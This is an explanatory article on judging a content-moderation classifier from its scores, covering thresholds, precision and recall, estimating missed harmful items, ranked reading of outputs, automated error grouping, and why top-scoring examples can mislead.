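# Inferring how a content classifier behaves from its scores, and finding the harmful cases it missed

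## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A content classifier is a program that scores a piece of content, such as a message, an image or a whole conversation, by how likely it is to be harmful. Most systems flag every item that scores at or above a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. Social networks use such classifiers to remove posts or queue them for moderators, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers.

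People who have to judge a classifier often see only the items it scored and their scores. The model may belong to another company, or it may be a neural network whose internal workings don't help explain a particular score. They try to work out from a long list of items and scores what the classifier responds to and how much harmful content it missed.

"Harmful" here means harmful under a written policy. A reviewer labels an item by applying the policy, so the same item can get different labels under different policies. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts test items into five tiers of severity and sets three different cutoffs for what counts as harmful. Its strict policy accepts only the benign tier, while its loose policy also accepts the low and moderate tiers. Flagging a moderately severe message is therefore correct under the strict policy but a mistake under the loose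 one, even though the message and its score are the same.

### A classifier in service

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that takes text and images and that any developer can use for free, within a rate limit. The model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and graphic violence, as well as one overall flag.

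The scores run from 0 to 1. Seven of the categories work on text only, and according to OpenAI's online guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in those, so that zero means the model made no assessment. An image can be flagged even when all its scores are below 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows an image flagged for violence whose highest score was 0.35. The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. A site that permits war films would have no reason to remove it, and the guide advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy. Rules built on the scores may also need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model, according to the guide.

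### Where the score comes from

Many classifiers get their score from a trained output layer. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and a final layer normally uses that state to predict the next word. Developers can replace the final layer with a small network that outputs one number per category, then train the whole model on labelled examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an earlier OpenAI classifier this way, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They used a separate output network for each of eight categories because a single shared one let the categories interfere with each other. A current system, *PGuard* (2026), uses the internal state of the chatbot's own model while it writes, so it can give a risk score for each new token (a word or piece of a word). It has different thresholds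 for the user's query and the response, so a score of 0.4 may flag one but not the other.

Other classifiers are language models that answer in words. The developer asks whether a message is safe or unsafe and looks at how strongly the model favours each word as its answer. Before it picks a word, the model gives every candidate a raw value. With u for the raw value of "unsafe" and s for that of "safe", the score is

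p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Ding and colleagues use this formula, as do Wang and Li (2025) in *OpenGuardrails*. The score depends only on the gap between the two values, so a gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" always gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The formula also ignores every other word. A model that puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 96% on other words still receives a score of 0.75, which looks fairly confident even though the model gave little probability to either label. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) computes its scores from two label words in the same way and, as its title indicates, examines how much those scores vary with the prompt. Because the score depends on both the model and the prompt, comparing scores from before and after a prompt change is in effect comparing two classifiers.

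The remaining common method is to ask the model to state a number. FlexGuard, the classifier that Ding and colleagues trained, writes a risk score from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. They trained it to make the number track severity, so a 90 means "very bad" more than "very probably bad". This took a lot of work with scored examples. Models without such training tend to repeat a few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in its judgements on a sentiment dataset. It gave eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

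Numbers like these leave few places to put a threshold. In that experiment, a user could discard the least confident 23.6% of predictions and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because no threshold was available in between. Ties on this scale also make it harder to read items in order of score. Merdjanovska and colleagues could spread the values out by weighting each digit by its token probability, but several commercial services do not return those probabilities.

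A score between 0 and 1 can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked that it is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 20% of the items scored 0.2 are harmful.

### The example corpus

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 messages, 5,000 are harmful under one fixed policy, and we assume the labels are correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 6,000 messages, of which 4,000 are harmful.

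The other 2,000 flagged messages are harmless, so they are false alarms, or false positives. The 1,000 harmful messages that the classifier didn't flag are misses, or false negatives. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 4,000 out of 6,000, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flagged, here 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%.

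Some of the misses score well below the threshold. The table divides the corpus into score bands, and its last two columns give the recall and precision with the threshold set at the bottom of each band.

| Score band | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above (flagged) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14,000 | 700 | 5% | 94% | 23.5% |
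| 0.01 to 0.1 | 80,000 | 200 | 0.25% | 98% | 4.9% |
| Below 0.01 | 900,000 | 100 | 0.011% | 100% | 0.5% |

A threshold of 0.1 would catch 700 more harmful messages but also flag 13,300 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged messages. If a moderator reviews them, the false alarms take up the moderator's time, but if they are deleted automatically, people lose harmless messages they wrote.

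A prevalence of 0.5% is within the wide range that researchers report. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports hateful content in 0.16% of tweets in representative Nigerian data. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe, under a broader notion of harm that included rudeness.

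These differences matter because precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. In the example corpus, the classifier wrongly flags 2,000 of 995,000 harmless messages, about 0.2%. Suppose that rate and the 80% recall stay the same but prevalence falls to 0.04%, the figure for self-harm. A million messages then contain 400 harmful ones. The classifier catches 320 of them and still wrongly flags about 2,000 harmless messages, so precision drops from 67% to 14%.

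Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here, though it is the measure most people would use. The classifier gets 4,000 harmful and 993,000 harmless messages right, for an accuracy of 99.7%, but a program that flags nothing scores 99.5%. With its threshold at 0.1, the classifier catches 94% of the harm, yet its accuracy is 98.4%, lower than that of the program that flags nothing.

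The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued that regulators should take it to mean precision and recall. The EU's harmonised reports now ask for accuracy, precision and recall. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), most platforms' self-reported values were near perfect. Notable exceptions were YouTube, which reported recall close to zero for its moderation of user content, and Facebook, which reported comparatively low recall.

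### Why false alarms come to light and misses do not

When the classifier flags a message, a moderator may review it, and the person who posted it has a reason to complain if it disappears. A harmful message that isn't flagged produces no notice and no queue entry. Unless another user reports it, it looks exactly like the 993,000 harmless messages around it.

Recall also takes more work to estimate than precision. To estimate precision in the example corpus, a team can read a few hundred of the 6,000 flagged messages, and about a third of those it reads will be false alarms. To estimate recall, it has to read unflagged messages, of which roughly one in a thousand is a miss. A random sample of a thousand would contain one miss on average, but could easily contain none or three.

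*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper from Meta, uses the appeals and user reports that platforms already receive to set lower bounds on errors. If a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals on the original evidence and under the same policy, then at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, allowing for appeals granted in error. This holds whichever users appealed. User reports that the platform confirms likewise give a lower bound on the number of misses. Forty confirmed reports in the example corpus would show that the classifier missed at least 40 messages, but not whether it missed 50 or 5,000. In private conversations with a chatbot, even the lower bound may be near zero, since a user who wanted harmful instructions and got them is unlikely to report it.

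Bluesky's moderation service had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, a recall of 22%. All six labels came from automated systems, so the recall of labels applied by hand was zero. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* links this to the fact that moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has surfaced. With only 27 unsafe posts in the sample, the true recall could be much higher or lower. Appeals against existing labels would not have revealed the other 21 posts, because they had no labels to appeal.

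Harmful prompts that one classifier misses can also end up labelled harmless in the data that developers use to train and test the next. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) scored 21,012 distinct prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot with OpenAI's moderation model and Perspective, a toxicity scorer that goes out of service after 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). They used the scores to choose 930 prompts for human annotators, and drew the harmless examples for their dataset from the low-scoring items. Annotators judged 1,850 items harmless across the paper's two sources, but the dataset contains 16,832 harmless examples, so most were included because of low scores, without a human reading them. A harmful prompt that both scorers rated low could therefore be labelled harmless in the dataset, and a new classifier that also missed it would be marked correct.

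### Understanding, finding and counting

People who review a classifier's outputs may have any of three goals, and a sample that suits one goal can be useless for another.

Understanding the classifier means working out which features of an item raise or lower its score. This involves comparing similar items with different scores, errors of both kinds, and sentences that differ in one word. Some of these items may be invented. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and could see only the outputs. They found that the services often relied on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed a good deal of hate expressed in coded language, and they wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. These findings show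 what the services respond to, but not how many hateful posts any one platform misses in a month, because the queries came from four research datasets rather than a platform's traffic.

A search for misses should aim to find as many as possible per hour of reading. In the example corpus, a reviewer finds one miss in every 20 messages scored between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with about one in 1,000 among randomly chosen unflagged messages and one in 9,000 among messages scored below 0.01. Markov and colleagues measured a similar gain when they gathered training data. About 40% of the items they selected with the help of scores were undesired in some category, compared with 3.4% of random items. However, many of the selected items already had high scores, so the 40% is the rate for all harmful content, not just misses.

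Counting misses requires a sample in which every unflagged item had a known chance of selection, so search results are unsuitable. If a team finds that 5% of messages scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 are harmful and applies that rate to all 994,000 unflagged messages, it will estimate 49,700 misses, about fifty times too many. If it reads the whole band, finds all 700 misses there and stops, it will calculate recall as 4,000 out of 4,700, or 85%, when the true figure is 80%. Sampling randomly within each band and weighting the bands by size avoids both errors. Wei and colleagues recommend a version of this because plain random sampling costs so much.

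One team can pursue all three aims at once if it records how each item was chosen. The OpenAI pipeline drew items in three parallel streams: some at random, some from those scored above a threshold, and some from those scored closest to 0.5. Only the random stream resembled the traffic as a whole, so a reviewer who pooled the three without recording which stream each item came from would not be able to estimate how common any type of content was.

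## Reading outputs in order of score

Ranked reading is a simple way to start understanding a classifier because it requires only the items and their scores. The reader sorts the items by score, reads selected parts of the list, and looks for what items with similar scores have in common. This should lead to a hypothesis about what raises or lowers the score.

### The procedure

The reader starts by removing near-duplicates. If someone posted the same advertisement 400 times with small changes, the copies may fill the top of the list, and reading them all teaches the reader about only one message. The reader can keep one copy and note how many there were. Copies with clearly different scores are worth comparing, though, since the few words that differ may explain the gap.

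The reader next looks at the highest-scoring items, the lowest-scoring items, and those just above and just below the threshold, perhaps 50 from each group. The reader also takes random samples of the flagged items, the unflagged items, and a wider band on each side of the threshold. In the example corpus, the top 50 messages are less than 1% of the 6,000 flagged ones. They may all be of one kind, in which case only the random sample of flagged messages shows what the classifier usually flags. The lowest-scoring items show what the classifier treats as safe, but misses are so rare among them that only about one batch of 50 in 180 would contain one.

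If reviewers have labelled some of the items, the reader can sort the errors too. False alarms go from the highest score down and misses from the lowest score up, so that the most confident mistakes come first. Some tools use a single list sorted by loss, which measures how far the score was from the label. For a score p, the usual loss is −ln(1 − p) if the item is harmless and −ln(p) if it is harmful, so a false alarm at 0.98 and a miss at 0.02 both have a loss of 3.9. Two separate lists are usually easier to learn from, because false alarms and misses tend to have different causes. Loss also ignores the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a harmless message scored 0.15 is a false alarm, but its loss is only 0.16, so it would be far down the list.

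The list of misses can include only harmful items that someone has labelled, so the reader needs a labelled test set, user reports or a search of the unflagged items.

For each error, the reader writes a short note on what might explain the score and which other errors share that feature, then groups the notes into categories and counts them. Finally, the reader writes a hypothesis that predicts the scores of unread items. It needs to be specific enough that those scores could prove it wrong, as with "Messages that report a threat will score above 0.5." "The classifier has trouble with context" is too vague to be useful because it fits almost any result.

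### What each part of the list can reveal

When a classifier confidently flags a harmless post, it is often relying on a surface cue. For example, a post that complains about a slur may quote it, and a classifier that relies on the word will give the post a high score. In *OLEA*, Grace, Seabrum and colleagues (2023) present a software library that reports a classifier's accuracy separately for each type of language. They tried it on a RoBERTa language model trained to detect offensive posts. Among messages that contained slurs, the model did well on the offensive ones but poorly on the inoffensive ones. It also wrongly flagged most sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to object to it. Hartmann and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial services.

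These faults vary from one classifier to the next. HateXplain, another model that Grace and colleagues tested, got most of the objections right but struggled with hate speech in altered spelling, which the RoBERTa model handled much better. One classifier's known weaknesses therefore suggest what to check in another, but don't show that it shares them.

Confident misses suggest gaps in what the classifier covers. A harmful message that scores 0.02 probably contains nothing the classifier responds to, perhaps because it uses a new word, an unfamiliar language or a code. *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection* (Otey, Biester and Wilson, 2025) cites a test in which Perspective scored texts with dog whistles (expressions that only certain groups are meant to understand) lower than texts with slurs. If a harmful message scores 0.45, the classifier has responded to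 something in it, and a lower threshold might catch it.

Items near the threshold may show where the policy is unclear. OLEA's results on COLD, a set of 2,016 social media messages that three annotators each judged, offer some indirect evidence for this. The RoBERTa model was right 70% of the time where all three agreed, but only 50% of the time where they split. Grace and colleagues didn't report whether the disputed messages also had middling scores. To check this directly, two reviewers can separately label the items around the threshold. If they often disagree, the policy needs clarifying before anyone can say which of those items are errors.

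### From a list to a hypothesis

Suppose a policy forbids threats, the threshold is 0.5 and a reader has picked out these invented messages.

| Score | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | He texted me "I'll kill you" and the police did nothing. | Harmless |
| 0.95 | I'll kill you if you come back here. | Harmful |
| 0.93 | My landlord says he'll break my legs. Who can I call? | Harmless |
| 0.88 | Mum will murder me when she sees this haircut. | Harmless |
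| 0.52 | Somebody ought to slap that referee. | Harmless, reviewers disagreed |
| 0.47 | Keep talking and you'll get a slap. | Harmful, reviewers disagreed |
| 0.05 | Nice shop. Shame if it caught fire. | Harmful |
| 0.02 | I know which bus your daughter takes. | Harmful |
| 0.01 | Which bus goes to the station? | Harmless |

The classifier may give a high score to any message that describes serious violence against a person, whoever is speaking and whether or not they mean it. This hypothesis explains the two highest false alarms, which are both from people reporting a threat. It also explains the haircut message, which an inability to tell reports from threats would not. The two confident misses fit too, because they are threats that don't mention an attack on anyone. The two messages about slapping are a question for whoever wrote the policy, which evidently doesn't specify whether minor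 violence counts.

The hypothesis predicts a high score for "The court heard that he stabbed her" and a low score for "You'd better watch your back". It also predicts a low score for "This hill is killing my knees", because nobody is being attacked. The reader can look for messages like these in the unread part of the corpus. If a message like the one about the hill scores 0.9, the verb alone may be enough to raise the score.

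These nine messages don't rule out other explanations. The top four all contain "will" or "'ll", so the classifier might be responding to violence in the future tense. If so, the past-tense sentence about the court should score much lower. Comparing versions of a message that differ by one word can help separate the two explanations.

### Counting the categories

Counting the errors in each category shows which categories matter, provided that the errors are a random sample and not just the most confident ones. Suppose a reader randomly samples 200 of the 2,000 false alarms in the example corpus and finds that 80 are reports of threats and 80 mention a family member. Each feature is then present in about 40% of all the false alarms, or about 800 of them, but that doesn't make them equally good explanations.

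Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures that separate such cases:

coverage = errors in the category / all errors

error ratio = errors in the category / correct decisions in the category

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 harmless reports of threats, and the classifier flags 800 of them and passes 200, for an error ratio of 4. Suppose also that 300,000 harmless messages mention a family member, and the classifier flags 800 of those. Their error ratio is 0.003, close to the 0.002 for harmless messages in general, so family members come up often in the errors because people mention them often in general. A reader can't learn this from the errors alone, because calculating the ratio also requires the items the classifier got right.

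The count also depends on how the reader defines the categories. Reports of threats could be one category or several, or the reader could merge them with jokes under "no real threat". *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models between the errors, the categories that researchers choose, and the underlying causes, which nobody observes directly. A category with many errors might combine several causes.

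It helps to define the categories using one set of errors and count them in another. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (2024), de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues did this with film and product reviews that every classifier they tested had wrongly labelled positive or negative. They drafted the categories on a small pilot sample, revised them on a second, discarded both samples, and applied the final categories to 60 new reviews from each of three datasets. Four people judged each review, and they reached consensus on a category for 81% of reviews. Two matching votes counted as consensus if the other two people disagreed with each other.

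Reviews that mixed praise and criticism were the main problem among the product reviews, while sarcasm was much more common among the film reviews. In a quarter to just over a third of cases, depending on the dataset, the judges thought the classifiers had got the review wrong despite clear cues in the text. They attributed up to a third of the supposed errors to wrong labels. All of the classifiers used the same kind of representation, produced by the language model BERT, so their shared mistakes may reflect BERT's limits, and a different model might have got some of these reviews right.

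### Tools that group errors automatically

Reading and sorting hundreds of errors takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the sorting. Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of similar items, called slices, on which a model does worse than average. They usually convert each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group items with similar embeddings.

In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) built a tool of this kind for text classifiers. It takes the 1% or 2% of items with the highest loss, groups them by their embeddings and asks GPT-3 to name each group. They ran it on sentiment classifiers for Yelp, Amazon and IMDB reviews, then measured accuracy on all the reviews that matched a group's name, including those the classifier had got right. One classifier was 95% accurate on Yelp reviews overall, but 90% accurate on 574 reviews of clubs and 72% accurate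 on 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. The waterfront result is based on only three errors, and the measurement included the same errors that had suggested the group. The club result is better evidence because it covers many more reviews, even though the drop in accuracy is smaller.

GPT-3 gave large groups generic names such as "customer reviews of products", so Rajani and colleagues split groups until each had fewer than 25 items. Most of the names they report are topics, and a name like "dentist reviews" doesn't explain why the classifier gets those reviews wrong. In their walk-through of the tool, reading the sorted list leads to something more useful, a hypothesis someone can test. A user reads the Yelp reviews with the highest loss, notices a mismatch between what customers expected and what they got, and then uses the groups to find more examples. The classifier turns out to do badly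 when a customer expected a bad experience and had a good one.

The choice of embedding makes a large difference. Otey and colleagues compared four kinds of embedding on the errors of two offensive-language classifiers, 196 in English and 106 in Levantine Arabic. They showed people four texts from one group and one from another and asked which was the intruder, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People picked out the English intruder 68% of the time with embeddings from a separate model trained to compare sentences, but only 28% of the time with the classifier's own last layer, which SEAL uses.

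The groups from the last layer mostly reflected the classifier's decision. About 97% of the English errors had the same predicted label as most of their group. Since these items were all errors, the groups did little more than separate false alarms from misses, which a reader can do without a tool. The sentence embeddings grouped the English errors mainly by which group of people the text was about. These groups are easier to recognise, but they are again topics and may be unrelated to the errors. For Arabic, the best method reached 32% and the sentence embeddings 13%, below chance. Otey and colleagues note that their Arabic models had learned only standard Arabic, while the posts were in dialect.

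Someone who has only scores can't see the classifier's last layer, but can run a sentence model on the texts. Another option is to search for combinations of words that distinguish the classifier's errors from its correct predictions, as Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) do in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*. Because this method compares errors with correct predictions, words that are merely common, like those for family members in the example corpus, shouldn't stand out.

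### Categories proposed by language models

Newer methods give the errors to a language model and ask it what they have in common. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. The model gave each mistake a short label, then merged the labels into 17 categories over several rounds. As a check, another model was shown an error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative will often be obviously wrong.

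Ashury-Tahan and colleagues selected tasks whose outputs could show what had gone wrong, and they note that many classification tasks provide no explanation. This is a problem when the method is applied to a content classifier. A score of 0.93 contains no reasoning to examine, so the language model has to guess the cause from the text. Otey and colleagues tried this with Mixtral, an open language model. One error was a harmless message, with "country" misspelt, that the classifier had flagged as hate speech. Mixtral listed features including the spelling, an abbreviated swear word, the question form, the punctuation and a comparison. Any of them might have raised the score, and Mixtral's answer doesn't help identify which one did.

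Stringham and colleagues tested whether such methods could recover error patterns that were already known. They sorted school maths problems and exam questions by skill or subject, and counted a skill or subject as a known pattern if a language model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They then gave GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asked what those questions had in common. Another model rated how well GPT-4o's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Across seven combinations of model and questions, this simple prompt scored between 2.9 and 4.5. It beat IntegrAI, an earlier method that groups embeddings, in five combinations, tied in one and lost in one.

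A method designed to contrast two sets of text, which also showed GPT-4o the correctly answered questions, gave worse results than the plain request in six of the seven. Although this seems to go against the advice to compare errors with correct decisions, the main reason for that comparison is to weed out patterns that don't exist. The rating used only the best match for each known pattern, so it didn't penalize a method for also proposing nonexistent ones.

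### Do the groups help people predict failures?

A group of errors is useful if it helps someone predict how the classifier will treat new items. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) used two language models in a loop to write and refine descriptions of a text classifier's systematic errors. People interpreted the errors over 25% more effectively from these descriptions than from examples of each group. This is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how often they were right.

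Descriptions can also make people's predictions worse. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict when a language model would fail on exam questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen improved, though they saw the same questions both times, so practice may explain part of the gain. On four subjects their predictions got worse, and on moral scenarios accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A hypothesis about a content classifier carries the same risk if it's unclear which messages it excludes.

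The most direct test of slice discovery used images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe a kind of image on which an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object in general. Students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of errors, compared with 49% and 73% when they saw groups from two slice discovery algorithms, PlaneSpot and Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

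Descriptions that fitted the images better were not clearly more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors within a type of image and leave out the images the detector got right. Someone shown 20 photos of broccoli on pizza that the detector missed could therefore conclude that it can't handle broccoli on pizza, even if it handled hundreds of other such photos well.

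Three students described each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that the algorithms produced, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. So a team reading a classifier's errors can have each person write down a hypothesis before they discuss the list. If the hypotheses differ, the team can look for messages on which those hypotheses predict different scores.

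## Why the highest-scoring examples can mislead

Most people start by reading the highest-scoring examples, which are the clearest and usually reveal a pattern within minutes. The pattern is often real, but it may describe only a small part of what the classifier flags, and these examples don't show how much of the flagged content it covers.

### One cause can fill the top of the list

Suppose 500 of the 4,000 harmful messages the classifier flags in the example corpus mention a weapon, and these 500 have the highest scores. The top 50 messages will then all mention a weapon, and a reader may conclude that the classifier detects talk of weapons. But messages that mention a weapon are only 12.5% of the correct detections. The other 3,500 could be insults, blackmail and threats without a weapon, and the reader would have to read 500 messages before seeing any of them.

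The table compares the top 50 with what a random sample of 50 flagged messages would contain on average.

| Kind of message | Top 50 | Random 50 of the 6,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mentions a weapon | 50 | 4 |
| Harmful, no weapon | 0 | 29 |
| Harmless (false alarm) | 0 | 17 |

The random sample can also miss rare kinds of message. If a kind makes up 5% of the flagged items, the sample has an 8% chance of containing no examples of it, and the chance rises to about 60% if the kind makes up only 1%.

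The top of the list also leaves out weapon messages that scored low. Suppose 300 of the classifier's 1,000 misses mention a weapon, perhaps by a slang name. The classifier then catches 500 of 800 harmful weapon messages, a recall of 62.5%, compared with 80% for harmful messages overall. The reader would think the classifier was especially good at catching weapon messages, when it misses them more often than other harmful messages. Harmless messages about kitchen knives would also be missing from the top, so the reader couldn't tell whether a weapon word alone raises the score.

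High-scoring examples can also be unusual because they combine several cues. A simple classifier might start every message at a raw value of −4, then add 3 for a weapon, 3 for threatening wording and 2 for an insult. It converts the total x to a score with 1 / (1 + e^−x), so a total of 0 gives 0.5, the threshold. A message with all three cues scores 0.98, but any two are enough to pass the threshold. An insult with either a threat or a weapon scores 0.73, while a single cue gives at most 0.27. Someone who reads only messages with all three cues may think that all three are necessary.

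The highest-scoring items also matter little to the choice of threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 affects only messages that score between those values, and they may have received their scores for different reasons than a message at 0.98 did. If more than 50 items tie at the maximum score, the "top 50" is an arbitrary selection from them.

### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. The paper examines images that researchers generate to make one part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible, so they can work out what that part detects. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict a function's other outputs from its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. Their result covers any function with outputs between 0 and 1,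 including a classifier's probabilities.

If a function's outputs run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error from only the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs, even when the function is known to be a neural network. They also proved that no method can reliably tell from those inputs whether a new input's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

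The proof uses two classifiers that agree on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring messages, but for a certain message in between, one gives a score of almost 0 and the other almost 1. A prediction based on the extremes would be the same for both classifiers, so it would be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. The same argument works if the two classifiers share their top 50 messages.

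This is a worst case. Real classifiers usually give similar messages similar scores, so the top-scoring messages provide some information about others like them. A reader with the full list can also check messages from the middle, and a few dozen would be enough to distinguish the two imaginary classifiers.

The result matters more when someone else chooses the examples. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a person who can modify a network can make the generated images show almost anything while barely changing how the network processes ordinary images. They concluded that an outside party, such as a regulator, can't reliably use such images to audit a network it didn't train. They also cite work showing that people can manipulate which real examples score highest. An auditor should therefore ask a vendor for a random sample of scored items as well as the highest-scoring ones.

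### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether top examples reveal what a part of a language model represents in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT converts a sentence into 768 numbers, each produced by a unit called a neuron. To interpret a neuron, researchers often look at the sentences that give it the highest values, which is ranked reading with a neuron's value in place of a classifier's score.

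The highest-scoring sentences for one neuron, number 221, followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. In questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described a character taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Someone who had seen only one corpus could have given a confident description of the neuron that failed on the other two.

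The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and each of 33 random directions, which are weighted sums of all 768 numbers with random weights. They also drew 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared.

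| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. Their patterns also covered more of the ten sentences, almost seven on average compared with five in the random sets. But random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, even though nobody had trained those directions to represent anything. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction to represent it.

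The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing.

The samples were small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of research on the internal features of neural networks. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard Wilson formula, are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top-ranked and random sentences is too large to be due to chance. The comparison between neurons and random directions is much less precise, so a moderate difference either way is possible.

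### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could use BERT's activations to tell, with high accuracy, which of the four corpora a sentence came from. The top sentences in each corpus therefore come from different regions of BERT's internal space, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble each other.

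Their second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will often be neighbours, so they will have something in common whatever the direction means. To test this, the researchers measured how much the distances among a direction's top sentences overlapped with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. Both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was statistically significant.

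Annotator error is the third reason the highest-scoring examples can mislead. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. A person working alone can easily see a pattern in random sentences. Each of the 29 random sets had two annotators, who found a pattern in 19 of the 58 readings (33%). Requiring both annotators to agree reduced the rate to 14%.

Unusual sentences add to the problem. For the Quora corpus, the top-ten lists of the 768 neurons contain 7,680 places. The 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of those places, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 lists. The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10%, so outliers alone don't explain it, but they can still waste a reader's time. If a moderation model returns a score for each category, the reader can check whether the same odd messages, such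 as very long or garbled ones, score highest in several categories. Those messages probably reveal little about any one category.

### How far this applies to a trained classifier

The experiment concerned units inside a model that nobody had trained for a particular task, so neuron 221 may not have any single meaning. A content classifier's output is different because its developers trained it to match labels, which give a high score a known intended meaning. If reviewers apply the policy to the top 50 messages and find that all 50 are harmful, that finding is not an illusion. The top messages in a second corpus would probably be different, but they should still be harmful.

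Knowing that the classifier is meant to detect harmful content doesn't reveal which cues produce the high scores. Messages that mention a weapon may also address the reader directly, name a time and use the future tense, and the label "harmful" fits each of these cues equally well. Corpora of gaming chat and school messages could each suggest a different explanation, just as the Quora questions and the novels did for neuron 221.

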